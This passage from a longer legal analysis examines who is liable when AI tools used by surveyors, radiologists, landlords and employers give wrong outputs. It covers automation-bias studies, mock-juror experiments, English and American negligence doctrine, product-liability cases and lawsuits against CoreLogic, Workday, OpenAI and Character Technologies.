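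Catching mistakes also depends on motivation. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed résumés with the help of AI. Those with the more accurate AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with a worse one stayed alert. An employer could pay reviewers to stay careful even when the work they check is nearly always correct, but Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon calculate that the necessary pay rises sharply as the tool improves, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder*.

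A better tool can still leave clients better off, even if it makes professionals less likely to catch its errors. Suppose a tool gets 100 of every 1,000 valuations badly wrong, and a surveyor misses 16% of the errors, as Wolfe's participants did. Sixteen bad valuations reach lenders. The vendor then improves the tool so that it gets only ten wrong, and the surveyor, now less alert, misses 30% of them. Only three bad valuations reach lenders. But a court will see one of those three, and an expert witness who already knows the figure was wrong will easily find the error.

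### The Swedish screening trial

The best evidence that professionals and AI can do well together comes from a Swedish trial, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. The AI sent each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers.

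Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. In both groups, radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer (the specificity). Cancers found between screenings were slightly less common in the AI group, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its goal, which was only to show that AI was not materially worse on this measure. AI also reduced the radiologists' workload.

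This trial should count for far more in decisions about using AI in screening than an experiment with 27 radiologists and a simulated product, but it doesn't contradict that experiment. A tool can mislead its users whenever it is wrong and still do a great deal of good if it is usually right. The published averages don't show how often a radiologist accepted a wrong reading, or how often the AI assigned a scan to only one radiologist, who missed a cancer that a second would have caught.

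Screening with AI still missed about a fifth of the cancers. If a woman whose cancer was missed sued, the screening trial's results would help the hospital defend its choice of tool, but they would not settle whether the radiologist who read her scan had been careful.

### What mock jurors decided

In the United States, a jury usually decides whether a doctor was negligent. Few verdicts about medical AI exist, so researchers describe an imaginary lawsuit to members of the public and ask them to decide it.

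Michael Bernstein and colleagues published the best-known of these experiments in the journal *NEJM AI* in June 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that more than 1,300 people took part. In one scenario a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other the radiologist missed an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned the AI's error rates.

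In the brain-bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the scenario mentioned no AI. When the AI had also missed the bleed, half did, so a tool that agreed with the radiologist gave little or no protection. When the AI had caught the bleed, nearly three-quarters sided with the patient. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty".

Some participants in the group where both had missed the bleed also learned the AI's false omission rate, the share of its all-clear results that are wrong. Among them, support for the patient fell from a half to a third. Bernstein suspects that people think AI is "magic" and become more forgiving once they know it makes mistakes. That may be right, but jurors could also have a sensible reason for the penalty, since a radiologist who missed the bleed despite a correct warning has less excuse than one who had no warning. Either way, a radiologist's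 lawyer will want the error rates in evidence, so a hospital should ask the vendor for them before buying the tool.

In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the team then tested whether a different way of working would help, using 282 participants and another case of a missed brain bleed that the AI had caught. Nearly 75% found against a radiologist who had read the scan once, with the AI's result already available. Only 53% did so when the radiologist had read it alone first and then again with the AI's result. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may see a single reading as passive deference to the machine. This explanation is odd, because the radiologist had rejected the AI's finding in both versions. Perhaps jurors gave credit for the extra effort. Reading alone first takes longer, but it may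 also reduce automation bias, which gives hospitals a second reason to consider it.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, tested a scenario about treatment. An AI system recommended either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy for a cancer patient, the doctor then gave one or the other, and the patient came to harm. On a seven-point scale, 1,202 American adults rated whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. Their average ratings were as follows:

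| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The AI's agreement raised the average rating by about 0.4 points whichever dose the doctor gave, and keeping to standard care raised it by about 0.3. So these participants gave the AI's recommendation at least as much weight as standard care. The differences are modest, and all four averages are on the favourable side of the scale.

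Lawsuits also give a lopsided picture of decisions to overrule a tool. A doctor who rejects wrong advice has a healthy patient and is not sued, while one who rejects correct advice may face a jury with the AI's finding in evidence. A professional worried mainly about being sued would be tempted to follow the tool, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that people already tend to do so.

### From a written scenario to a real trial

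Participants in these studies read a short account and answered questions on their own. Real jurors hear expert witnesses disagree, watch lawyers cross-examine them, may see the injured patient in court, and have to deliberate together. So if 75% of individuals side with the patient, that doesn't mean the patient has a 75% chance of winning. Many claims also never reach a jury because they settle before trial.

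Tacconelli and colleagues told participants that the doctor's decision had caused the harm, so participants did not have to decide causation, which is often the hardest thing for a patient to prove. They also used a single cancer case and acknowledge that people may judge other kinds of treatment differently. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether the double reading would help a radiologist when the AI had also missed the problem. These experiments are better evidence that a fact about the tool can sway jurors than of how much it would sway them in court.

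They are an even weaker guide to England, where a judge normally decides a negligence claim without a jury. The closest comparison may be the 248 German doctors whom Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. The doctors were more lenient than the American public, but when the AI's advice matched standard care, they too rated rejecting it as less reasonable (5.31) than accepting it (6.03). Expert evidence may therefore not remove the AI penalty. But the doctors all came from university hospitals and may not be typical of the experts whom courts appoint.

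### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had limited control over it. The operator then protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly manually. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours monitoring highly automated aircraft. One pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down. The official report also listed problems with training and with the aircraft's feedback to its crew, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice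 up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft.

American aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, no matter how much of the flying the software does. The RICS standard on AI treats the named surveyor much the same way.

People don't always blame the operator. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the public blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have known about the malfunction unless a patient complained of pain. A professional who signs an assessment is in a worse position, because noticing errors is part of the job.

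Elish writes about public blame, not legal liability, and accepts that holding humans accountable is reasonable, since machines can't answer to society in the same way. Her article therefore doesn't show that courts reach the wrong result. But American juries are drawn from the public, and the mock jurors were harshest on the radiologist when the AI had performed well.

The obvious objection is that a surveyor is not much like a pilot in a falling aircraft, because the surveyor chose the tool, could read its warnings, had time to look for comparable sales and could have refused to sign. The lender pays the surveyor partly so that somebody will take responsibility for the figure. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* took a similar view of doctors, and thought that one who simply trusted the machine would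 be at fault because "the doctor is still supposed to be overseeing it". Chin, Blake and Rizzi similarly argue in *Civil Liability for AI Clinical Tools in Western Australia* that health professionals should weigh the risks and benefits of a tool as they would those of a treatment, because they assume responsibility for the patient's care. They also discuss the opposing view that a tool can steer a clinician's judgement so strongly, or hide its workings so well, that its supplier should share the liability.

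The reply is convincing for a surveying firm that buys a tool to save time and then skips the checks, but less so for a hospital radiologist who didn't choose the software and can't decide how many scans to read in a day. An NHS trust in England is normally liable for its employees' negligence, so a radiologist it employs would seldom pay the damages personally, but could still face a disciplinary hearing and bad publicity.

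The reply is no excuse for the vendor either. The surveyor may deserve to be sued for signing the £500,000 valuation, but the vendor built the tool that produced the figure and probably knows far more than the surveyor about when it goes wrong.

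## When does the vendor owe a duty of care?

The surveyor in the example has a contract with the vendor and can sue under it for whatever its terms allow. The lender has no such contract and its loss is purely financial, so a court in England or the United States will want a special reason to make the vendor pay. The law developed around people who gave careless answers to questions, and it is awkward to apply to software.

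### Careless statements in English law

The claimant in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* was an advertising agency that was personally liable for the advertisements it booked for clients. Before committing more money for one client, Easipower, the agency had its bank ask Easipower's bank, Heller, whether the company was financially sound. Heller answered that it was good for its ordinary business. Easipower went into liquidation, and the agency lost about £17,000. The agency had paid Heller nothing, but the House of Lords accepted that a bank in Heller's position could assume responsibility for its answer. The agency's claim failed because Heller had headed its answer "without responsibility". Parliament has since limited the effect of such disclaimers, as a later section explains.

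In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), a case about auditors, Lord Oliver summarised when the duty arises:

1. The adviser knows, or can infer, what the claimant needs the advice for.
2. The adviser knows that the advice will reach the claimant, by name or as one of an identifiable group, for that purpose.
3. The adviser knows that the claimant is likely to act on it without making independent enquiries.
4. The claimant does act on it and loses money.

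The UK Supreme Court applies these conditions strictly. In *Playboy Club London v Banca Nazionale del Lavoro* (2018), a casino wanted to know whether a gambler could cover his cheques. To be discreet, it had an associated company ask his bank without mentioning the casino. The bank carelessly vouched for him, but it owed a duty only to the company that had asked. In *Steel v NRAM* (2018), a Scottish appeal that English lawyers also rely on, a borrower's solicitor wrongly told the lender that the borrower was repaying the whole loan. The lender gave up its security without looking at its own file, and it lost the case because a lender in that position should have checked.

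### Section 552 in the United States

American courts usually start from section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private group of judges, lawyers and academics. The Restatement isn't binding by itself, but most states have adopted section 552 or something close to it.

The rule applies to someone who, in the course of business, supplies false information to guide others in their business transactions. The supplier is liable if it failed to take reasonable care in obtaining or communicating the information and the claimant lost money by justifiably relying on it. The claimant must belong to a limited group that the supplier meant to guide or knew the recipient would pass the information to. The loss must come from the transaction the supplier had in mind or a substantially similar one.

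So the supplier doesn't need to know the claimant's name. In *Sage v Blagg Appraisal* (2009), an Arizona appeals court used section 552 to let a home buyer sue an appraiser (valuer) the lender had hired. The House of Lords had reached a similar result for English buyers of ordinary houses in *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989). Both cases involved a human valuer.

### Whose statement is a tool's figure?

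A claimant has to attribute the tool's output to a person or company. According to A&O Shearman, the UKJT thinks the developer of a model or an application is unlikely to count as "making a statement" to a chatbot's users. The business that presents the chatbot as communicating with its authority is more likely to count. A Canadian tribunal took that approach in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), where an airline's chatbot had misinformed a bereaved passenger about discounted fares. The airline suggested the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal ordered the airline to pay. It saw no reason for the passenger to have checked the chatbot's answer against another page of the same website.

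A valuation tool's output is easier to attribute to its vendor than a chatbot's, because the vendor designed the tool to produce one kind of figure and the surveyor pays for that figure. The vendor can best counter this by clearly labelling the output as AI-generated and saying that nobody has reviewed it. The taskforce thinks a provider that does so is less likely to count as the maker of that output.

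Such a provider may still be making implied statements about how it built and tested the tool, and a claimant may have a stronger case based on these. A claim in a brochure that nine valuations in ten fall within 5% of the sale price is a statement made by people. If they tested the tool carelessly, the surveyor can rely on *Hedley Byrne* without arguing about whether software makes statements.

The vendor sells to surveyors, many of whom value houses for mortgage lenders, so it can hardly deny knowing who uses its figures and why. But the developer of a general-purpose chatbot may not know whether an answer will be used in a valuation or a school essay.

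Reliance without checking is the hardest condition for a claimant to meet. RICS rules require the surveyor to judge whether the output is reliable, and the vendor's own documents probably recommend checking it. The vendor can therefore argue that it never expected anyone to lend money on an unchecked figure. The experiments on automation bias make this argument less convincing, because a vendor that knows how people use such tools can foresee that some will sign off the output without checking it. But *Steel* requires the reliance to be reasonable as well as foreseeable, and section 552 similarly requires it to be justifiable.

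An American vendor might also argue that a valuation is an opinion and so can't be false information. In *Patel v Zillow* (2019), homeowners complained that a property website's automated estimates undervalued their homes. A federal appeals court rejected their claims under Illinois consumer law, partly because the site clearly presented the figures as estimates. But American courts do hold appraisers liable for careless valuations, which are also opinions.

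### The economic loss rule and "computer malpractice"

The American economic loss rule generally prevents people from suing in tort, the law of civil wrongs outside contract, when a product or a broken contract has cost them only money. In *East River Steamship v Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the US Supreme Court applied the rule under maritime law to ship turbines that had damaged only themselves, partly because the buyer could have negotiated a warranty.

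The rule varies by state, and many states make an exception for negligent misrepresentation. Illinois applies this exception to businesses that supply information to guide other people's business dealings, but not to those whose information merely accompanies a product. A vendor whose tool only produces valuations would fall closer to the exception than one selling office software with a valuation feature.

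Software buyers have also tried to get around the rule by suing programmers for "computer malpractice", because many states let clients sue professionals in tort for careless work. In *Chatlos Systems v National Cash Register* (1979), a company had bought a computer system that never did most of what the seller promised. A federal judge in New Jersey awarded the company damages for breach of warranty but refused to create a new tort just because computers were complicated and important to business. Later courts have mostly agreed. Programmers don't need a licence, have no common compulsory training and answer to no disciplinary body, so courts have no settled professional standard to apply.

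Courts occasionally make exceptions. In *Diversified Graphics v Groves* (1989), a federal appeals court held the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney to a professional standard for its work helping a client choose a computer system. The firm's own written guidelines for that work incorporated standards from the accountants' professional body.

The usual reasoning is less persuasive for a tool that does part of a professional's job. A court might not know what a reasonably competent programmer would do, but valuers have been measuring the accuracy of valuations for decades. Since October 2025, US federal rules have required mortgage lenders to have quality controls for the automated valuation models they use. Those rules bind lenders, not vendors, but they would give an expert witness a starting point.

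Judges also had few chances to reconsider the question before the current wave of AI. *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a 2024 review by Michelle Mello and Neel Guha of Stanford University, covers 51 American cases in which software allegedly contributed to a physical injury. The cases fall roughly into three groups: faulty software for managing care, doctors' reliance on software when making decisions, and faults in software built into medical devices. Most involved conventional software, and because all were about injuries, they offer little guidance on a lender that has only lost money. The vendor cases decided since then are mainly about discrimination.

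### General-purpose models and specialised tools

The UKJT's Legal Statement distinguishes between developers by how narrow their product is. In its example of a narrow product, a tool that helps radiologists read scans, the developer may owe a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that the output was likely to contain errors, that radiologists would find them difficult to detect, and that they would cause harm.

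The developer of a general-purpose model is in a safer position than the vendor. The taskforce thinks the developer is unlikely to owe a duty for harm from uses that it could not foresee, or that somebody else had not tested enough. Such a model has so many uses that a claimant may struggle to show that a particular one was foreseeable. If a vendor builds a valuation tool on a general-purpose model, the lender is therefore even less likely to succeed against the developer than against the vendor. A developer that sold a version of its model specifically for valuing houses would presumably lose much of this protection.

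The radiology example resembles *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the case on which modern English negligence law is built. A woman said she had fallen ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposed snail. The manufacturer owed her a duty partly because nobody was likely to inspect the drink before it reached her. A diagnostic error that a competent radiologist would probably miss is somewhat like the hidden snail. If a hospital could show that its vendor knew about studies in which radiologists accepted wrong suggestions, the vendor would have trouble arguing that the radiologist was a reliable safeguard. A lender can't use this argument, because its loss is purely financial.

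Other parts of the Legal Statement should worry vendors. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce as saying that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm an AI causes when acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. This is hard to reconcile with the protection for general-purpose models. The taskforce adds that liability depends heavily on the system's limits and on how closely someone supervised it, or should have.

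The taskforce also thinks a developer may be more likely to have assumed a duty if it has sent software updates to deal with risks of harm. It relies on *Tulip Trading v Bitcoin Association* (2023), in which the Court of Appeal found it arguable that developers who actively updated cryptocurrency software owed duties to the currency's owners. A&O Shearman find the idea surprising, since it seems to punish vendors for fixing their products, but doubt that vendors will stop fixing them. A vendor that leaves a known fault in place makes a loss more likely, and may have breached a duty it owed anyway.

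### CoreLogic and the rejected tenant

In April 2016 Carmen Arroyo asked to move to a larger apartment in Connecticut so that her son Mikhail, who had suffered a serious brain injury, could live with her. The property manager, WinnResidential, ran his details through CrimSAFE, a screening tool sold by CoreLogic. The tool reported a criminal record, and WinnResidential turned him down. The record was a pending shoplifting charge, which was later withdrawn.

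Arroyo and a housing charity sued CoreLogic under the federal Fair Housing Act, arguing that the tool disproportionately excluded Hispanic and Black applicants. They relied on disparate impact, a legal theory that allows a claim over an unjustified practice that harms one group more than others, even if nobody meant to discriminate. CoreLogic won after a ten-day trial and won again on appeal in the Second Circuit, in *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026). The appeal judges dismissed the charity's claim because the charity had suffered no injury of its own.

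The appeal court accepted that the Act can apply to a company that isn't a landlord. Arroyo lost because she could not show that CoreLogic had directly caused the refusal. WinnResidential had chosen which kinds of offence mattered and how far back to look, and it made the final decision on every application. It had set up the tool so that on-site staff couldn't see the full record. The report they could see included an instruction to "verify the applicability of these records", but the leasing agent simply told Arroyo that the application had failed. In a related proceeding, WinnResidential said it didn't know the details because it had "trust" in CoreLogic's reports.

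A vendor facing a negligence claim will cite this case, but it should help only a little. Under the Fair Housing Act, the harm must follow at the first step after the defendant's conduct, and foreseeability alone isn't enough. Negligence law is usually less strict, and a foreseeable careless act by someone in between doesn't necessarily excuse the first wrongdoer.

The facts also differ. The appeal court described CoreLogic's information as accurate, and Arroyo's real objection was to how the landlord used it, whereas the lender complains that the £500,000 figure was wrong. The surveyor didn't set the model's criteria and probably couldn't have.

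### Workday and the rejected job applicant

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and was rejected every time. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within the hour. In February 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*).

The federal statutes on race, age and disability discrimination in employment apply to employers and define an employer to include its agents. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday was its customers' agent, because they had given it part of the traditional job of choosing whom to hire. She dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but allowed the disparate-impact claims to continue.

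In May 2025 the judge in the Workday case provisionally let other applicants over 40 join the age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that she saw the main question as whether the system disadvantaged these applicants, and thought common evidence could answer it regardless of how much weight each employer gave the system's recommendations. HR Dive reports that she has since rejected Workday's argument that a recent Supreme Court decision undermined job applicants' right to bring such a claim.

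Lin went further under California law in June 2026. Workday argued that it could be liable only if its customers were, but she held that it was answerable for its own part in hiring on their behalf, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up that group and refuse the wider class actions the applicants want. Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and said that each customer switches on and configures the features in question. A hearing on the class actions is due in March 2027, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek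 Class Action* (2026). Nobody has yet proved that the software discriminates.

Workday's description of itself sounds much like CoreLogic, and much of the difference in results so far comes from the stage each case had reached. Arroyo had to prove her case at trial, whereas Mobley only had to make plausible allegations. Mobley also alleged a larger role for the software. CrimSAFE looked for records that the landlord had asked for, while Workday's tools allegedly scored applicants and rejected some without human review. If the evidence shows that employers controlled the process, Workday could still win for much the same reason CoreLogic did.

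The agency theory doesn't transfer easily to negligence. Discrimination statutes impose a duty on employers and extend it to their agents, so Mobley can establish a duty by showing that Workday is an agent. Under ordinary American or English law, an agent is liable for its own wrongs, but a claimant still has to show that the agent owed them a duty. Calling the valuation vendor the surveyor's agent would not establish that the vendor owed the lender a duty. Both courts also looked at how much of the decision the customer had handed over. That factor does transfer to negligence, and the UKJT also considers it important.

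### Nippon Life and the chatbot's legal advice

Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against the insurer Nippon Life, then tried to undo the settlement. The complaint alleges that she used ChatGPT to file 21 motions, a subpoena, and eight notices and statements, and to start a new lawsuit after the court turned her down.

Nippon sued the chatbot's developer, OpenAI, in federal court in Chicago. Its complaint (Nippon Life, 2026) makes three claims under Illinois law: interference with a contract, practising law without a licence, and abuse of process. Nippon wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sues OpenAI for practising law*. In May 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and doesn't practise law (The Law Reporters, *OpenAI Urges Court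 to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*, 2026). The court had not ruled on the claims by then.

Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the claims for interference and abuse of process are more promising than the licensing claim because they require only that OpenAI's system foreseeably produced meritless filings that harmed someone else. That seems to understate what Nippon must prove. Interference with a contract in Illinois requires the defendant to have known about the contract and intentionally induced its breach. The complaint, quoted in ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, says that ChatGPT "was aware" of the settlement, but a court would have to decide whether that means OpenAI knew about it.

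Nippon didn't claim negligence, and section 552 would not have helped it, because it never relied on anything ChatGPT produced. Dela Torre did rely on ChatGPT, so if she sued OpenAI over bad advice, her position would be much closer to that of the client in the *Hedley Byrne* line of cases. But she would have to explain why she kept trusting the advice after a judge had rejected it.

### The valuation tool's vendor

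The surveyor can rely on established law to show that the vendor owed a duty of care. English law normally implies a promise of reasonable care into a contract for services. Counsel's *Chatbots duty of care* notes that someone who provides advice or information under a contract usually owes a parallel duty in tort. The vendor was paid for the £500,000 figure and knew who would use it and for what purpose. Its terms may still narrow the duty or limit what the surveyor can recover.

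The harder question is whether the vendor was careless, since even a well-built automated valuation model will sometimes be 25% too high. If the house had hidden defects and the vendor had warned that its tool ignores condition, the surveyor probably can't show that the vendor did anything wrong. If the vendor had loaded the wrong floor areas for a whole postcode, and an ordinary check would have revealed the mistake, the surveyor has a good case. The vendor would then argue that the surveyor should have noticed too. The taskforce's examples of contributory negligence include ignoring a system's warnings and failing to step in when errors first appear. Contributory negligence reduces a claimant's damages but never eliminates them.

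The lender's claim against the vendor is much weaker in England. The lender can probably satisfy the first two of Lord Oliver's conditions, since the vendor knew that surveyors would use its figures in valuations for lenders. But any reliance by the lender was on the surveyor who signed the valuation. The lender paid the surveyor to exercise independent judgement, and the vendor was entitled to expect that the surveyor would.

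The chain of contracts is another obstacle. In *Simaan v Pilkington Glass (No 2)* (1988), a building contractor sued the manufacturer that had supplied its subcontractor with glass of the wrong colour. The Court of Appeal held that the manufacturer owed the contractor no duty of care for the purely financial loss, because each company had chosen whom to contract with and could sue that party. An English court would probably expect the lender to sue the surveyor, and the surveyor to sue the vendor.

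The result could change if the surveyor did less. Suppose the vendor designed a report for lenders with its own name and figure on the front, knew that surveyors signed hundreds a day, and told lenders that they could rely on the figure. The vendor would then struggle to argue that it had expected an independent check, and the lender would have a statement that the vendor had addressed to lenders.

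In a US state that follows section 552, the lender might have a reasonable claim even without such a report. The lender belongs to a limited group that the vendor knew would receive the figure, and the mortgage loan is the transaction in question. The lender would still have to show that the vendor was careless, get past the state's economic loss rule, and persuade a jury that it was justified in relying on a figure it had paid an appraiser to check.

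## Can a wrong recommendation be a defective product?

A negligence claim against the vendor fails if the claimant can't prove that the vendor was careless. Product liability can remove the need for that proof. If a faulty kettle burns down a family's kitchen, the manufacturer generally has to pay even if it took every reasonable precaution. To use the same rule against the vendor of an AI tool, a claimant has to show that the tool is a product, that it was defective, and that the law covers the kind of harm it caused. A patient whose tumour the tool missed may be able to show all three in some countries, but the mortgage lender in the example would fail on the third almost everywhere.

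### Three kinds of defect

The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998) sorts defects into three kinds, and most US states use some version of them.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the producer's design, such as a crack in one bottle out of thousands. The producer is liable however careful it was. Software rarely has such defects because every customer runs the same program, but a corrupted update on one hospital's server would probably qualify. A claimant could also try to argue the same against a vendor that loaded the wrong floor areas for a postcode, since the vendor meant to load the right ones.

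A design defect affects every copy of a product. Under the Restatement, the claimant has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Some states ask instead whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. A patient might argue that the vendor should have trained its tool on more scans of dense breast tissue, or set it to flag more doubtful scans. The vendor would reply that flagging more scans also raises more false alarms. One missed tumour on its own is weak evidence of a design defect, since even the AI screening that did well in the Swedish trial missed some cancers.

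A product has a warning defect if it comes without reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk. If a tool works badly on images from older scanners, the vendor should tell hospitals. A vendor has a good defense to this kind of claim if its documents clearly say that its automated valuation model ignores a property's condition.

In design and warning cases, American courts largely ask what a reasonable producer would have done. This is close to a negligence test, so "strict" product liability helps these claimants less than its name suggests.

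### Air charts and mushrooms

The Restatement defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially for use or consumption, and includes things like electricity when their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property. This leaves it unclear whether software is a product. The most useful American cases on whether information can be a product concern information printed on paper.

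Jeppesen published charts that show pilots how to descend to an airport they can't see. *Aetna Casualty v Jeppesen* (1981) concerned an airliner that crashed on its approach to Las Vegas. The numbers on the chart were correct, but two of its drawings seemed to be at the same scale, though one covered 3 miles and the other 15. A federal appeals court accepted that the chart was a defective product. In *Saloomey v Jeppesen* (1983), the chart wrongly showed a full instrument landing system at an airport in West Virginia, and another appeals court also treated mass-produced charts as products. *Brocklesby v United States* (1985) was the broadest of the three rulings, because it held Jeppesen liable for faithfully reproducing a government landing procedure that was itself faulty.

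In *Winter v G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which mushrooms they had picked were safe to eat, and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. The court that had decided *Brocklesby* refused to hold the publisher liable. It said that product liability law was made for tangible things, and that strict liability for ideas would discourage people from publishing them. It distinguished the *Brocklesby* charts as highly technical tools, more like a compass than a book about how to use one. It also remarked in passing that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be a product.

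The distinction between charts and books captures a difference in use, though it is a little strained, because a pilot and a mushroom picker both trust their lives to what they read. A pilot in cloud follows the chart, whereas readers of a book are supposed to think about what it says. By that standard, an AI tool looks most like a chart when its user just follows it, and most like a book when its user has to exercise judgement. A vendor that tells surveyors to treat its figure as one opinion among several therefore also improves its defence to a product claim.

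A later case, *Rodgers v Christie* (2020), involved something closer to a professional tool. The Public Safety Assessment is a scoring formula that gives New Jersey judges a recommendation on whether to release defendants before trial. A woman sued the foundation behind it after her son was murdered, allegedly by a man released a few days earlier. A federal appeals court rejected her claim, holding that the assessment was not a product under New Jersey law, partly because information, guidance and recommendations are not products. The decision is not a binding precedent, and New Jersey's courts could take a different view.

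### Garcia v Character Technologies

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, and Google.

She first had to deal with the older cases. The Dispatch notes that courts had refused to treat the video game *Mortal Kombat* and the role-playing game *Dungeons & Dragons* as products in lawsuits over a homicide and a suicide, because those claims arose from the games' ideas. In more recent suits against the Lyft and Grindr apps, courts separated an app's design from its content. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) traces the same approach to the litigation over addiction to social media.

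On 21 May 2025 the federal court in Florida let most of the case go ahead, including the product claim. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?*, the app counted as a product so long as the alleged defect came from its design. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes the order as excluding claims about "ideas or expressions within the app". The judge acknowledged that what the characters said to the boy may have harmed him, but reasoned that the conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

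That last step matters a great deal for professional tools. If a design claim can include harm from the words that the design made possible, a patient can say she is suing over the training data and settings that led the tool to produce the sentence "no abnormality found", rather than over the sentence itself.

This argument probably works for a diagnostic tool, though less easily than it did in *Garcia*. Some of the defects alleged there, such as the lack of an effective age check, had nothing to do with whether the content was true, and the vendor could have fixed them without changing it. When a tool's only job is to give an answer, a complaint about its design is nearly the same as a complaint about its answer. If courts rejected every such claim, diagnostic software would fall outside product liability, but if they accepted them all, they would in effect be imposing liability for wrong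 information. The sensible middle course is to treat a wrong answer as evidence of a defective design rather than as a defect in itself, much as a crash is evidence about a car's brakes. The patient would still have to identify a bad design choice and a better alternative.

*Garcia* also affects developers. Google argued that it hadn't made the app, but the complaint alleged that Google supplied the underlying model and helped to integrate it, and that the integration made the app defective. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, takes the ruling to suggest that any company supplying a model for someone else's product could face such a claim. That may go too far, since Garcia alleged that Google was closely involved, and a developer that only sells access to a general-purpose model has a better defence.

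The ruling came at an early stage, when the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury will hear the case and no appeal court will review the ruling. Other parents have made product claims against OpenAI over ChatGPT, beginning with *Raine v OpenAI* in August 2025, and those cases may produce firmer law.

None of this helps the mortgage lender, whose claim would still run into the economic loss rule.

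### Does the professional shield the vendor?

A patient usually never sees the tool, so the vendor can hardly warn her directly. American courts dealt with a similar problem in prescription drug cases. Under the learned-intermediary rule, a manufacturer satisfies its duty to warn by adequately warning the doctor, who knows the patient and can weigh the risks. A federal appeals court coined the term "learned intermediary" in *Sterling Drug v Cornish* (1966), a case about a drug that damaged patients' eyesight. Nearly every state now accepts the rule for prescription drugs, and courts often apply it to medical devices.

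The rule suits a diagnostic tool fairly well. If a vendor tells a hospital that its tool often misses small tumours in dense tissue, and the radiologist relies on the tool despite reading this, the patient's complaint is about the radiologist. The patient's failure-to-warn claim against the vendor also fails if a better warning would not have changed what the radiologist did.

But the rule protects a vendor only if its warning was adequate. A line in the manual telling users to verify all results gives a radiologist no specific risk to weigh, and a detailed warning may reach only the manager who bought the software. The rule is also mainly a defense against claims of failure to warn. It doesn't excuse a manufacturing defect, and a warning is a poor substitute for a safer design that the vendor could reasonably have adopted.

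In studies of automation bias, even experienced radiologists often accept an AI tool's wrong suggestion. A patient could therefore argue that the vendor should have hidden the tool's result until the radiologist had recorded their own view. If that would have been inexpensive and effective, it is a reasonable alternative design, and the radiologist's qualifications alone don't defeat the claim.

Outside medicine, some states let suppliers rely on a knowledgeable buyer to pass on warnings. The California Supreme Court allowed this in *Webb v Special Electric* (2016), an asbestos case, provided the supplier had good reason to trust the buyer. A vendor of valuation tools could make a similar argument about surveyors, but would seldom need to, because the loss is usually only financial.

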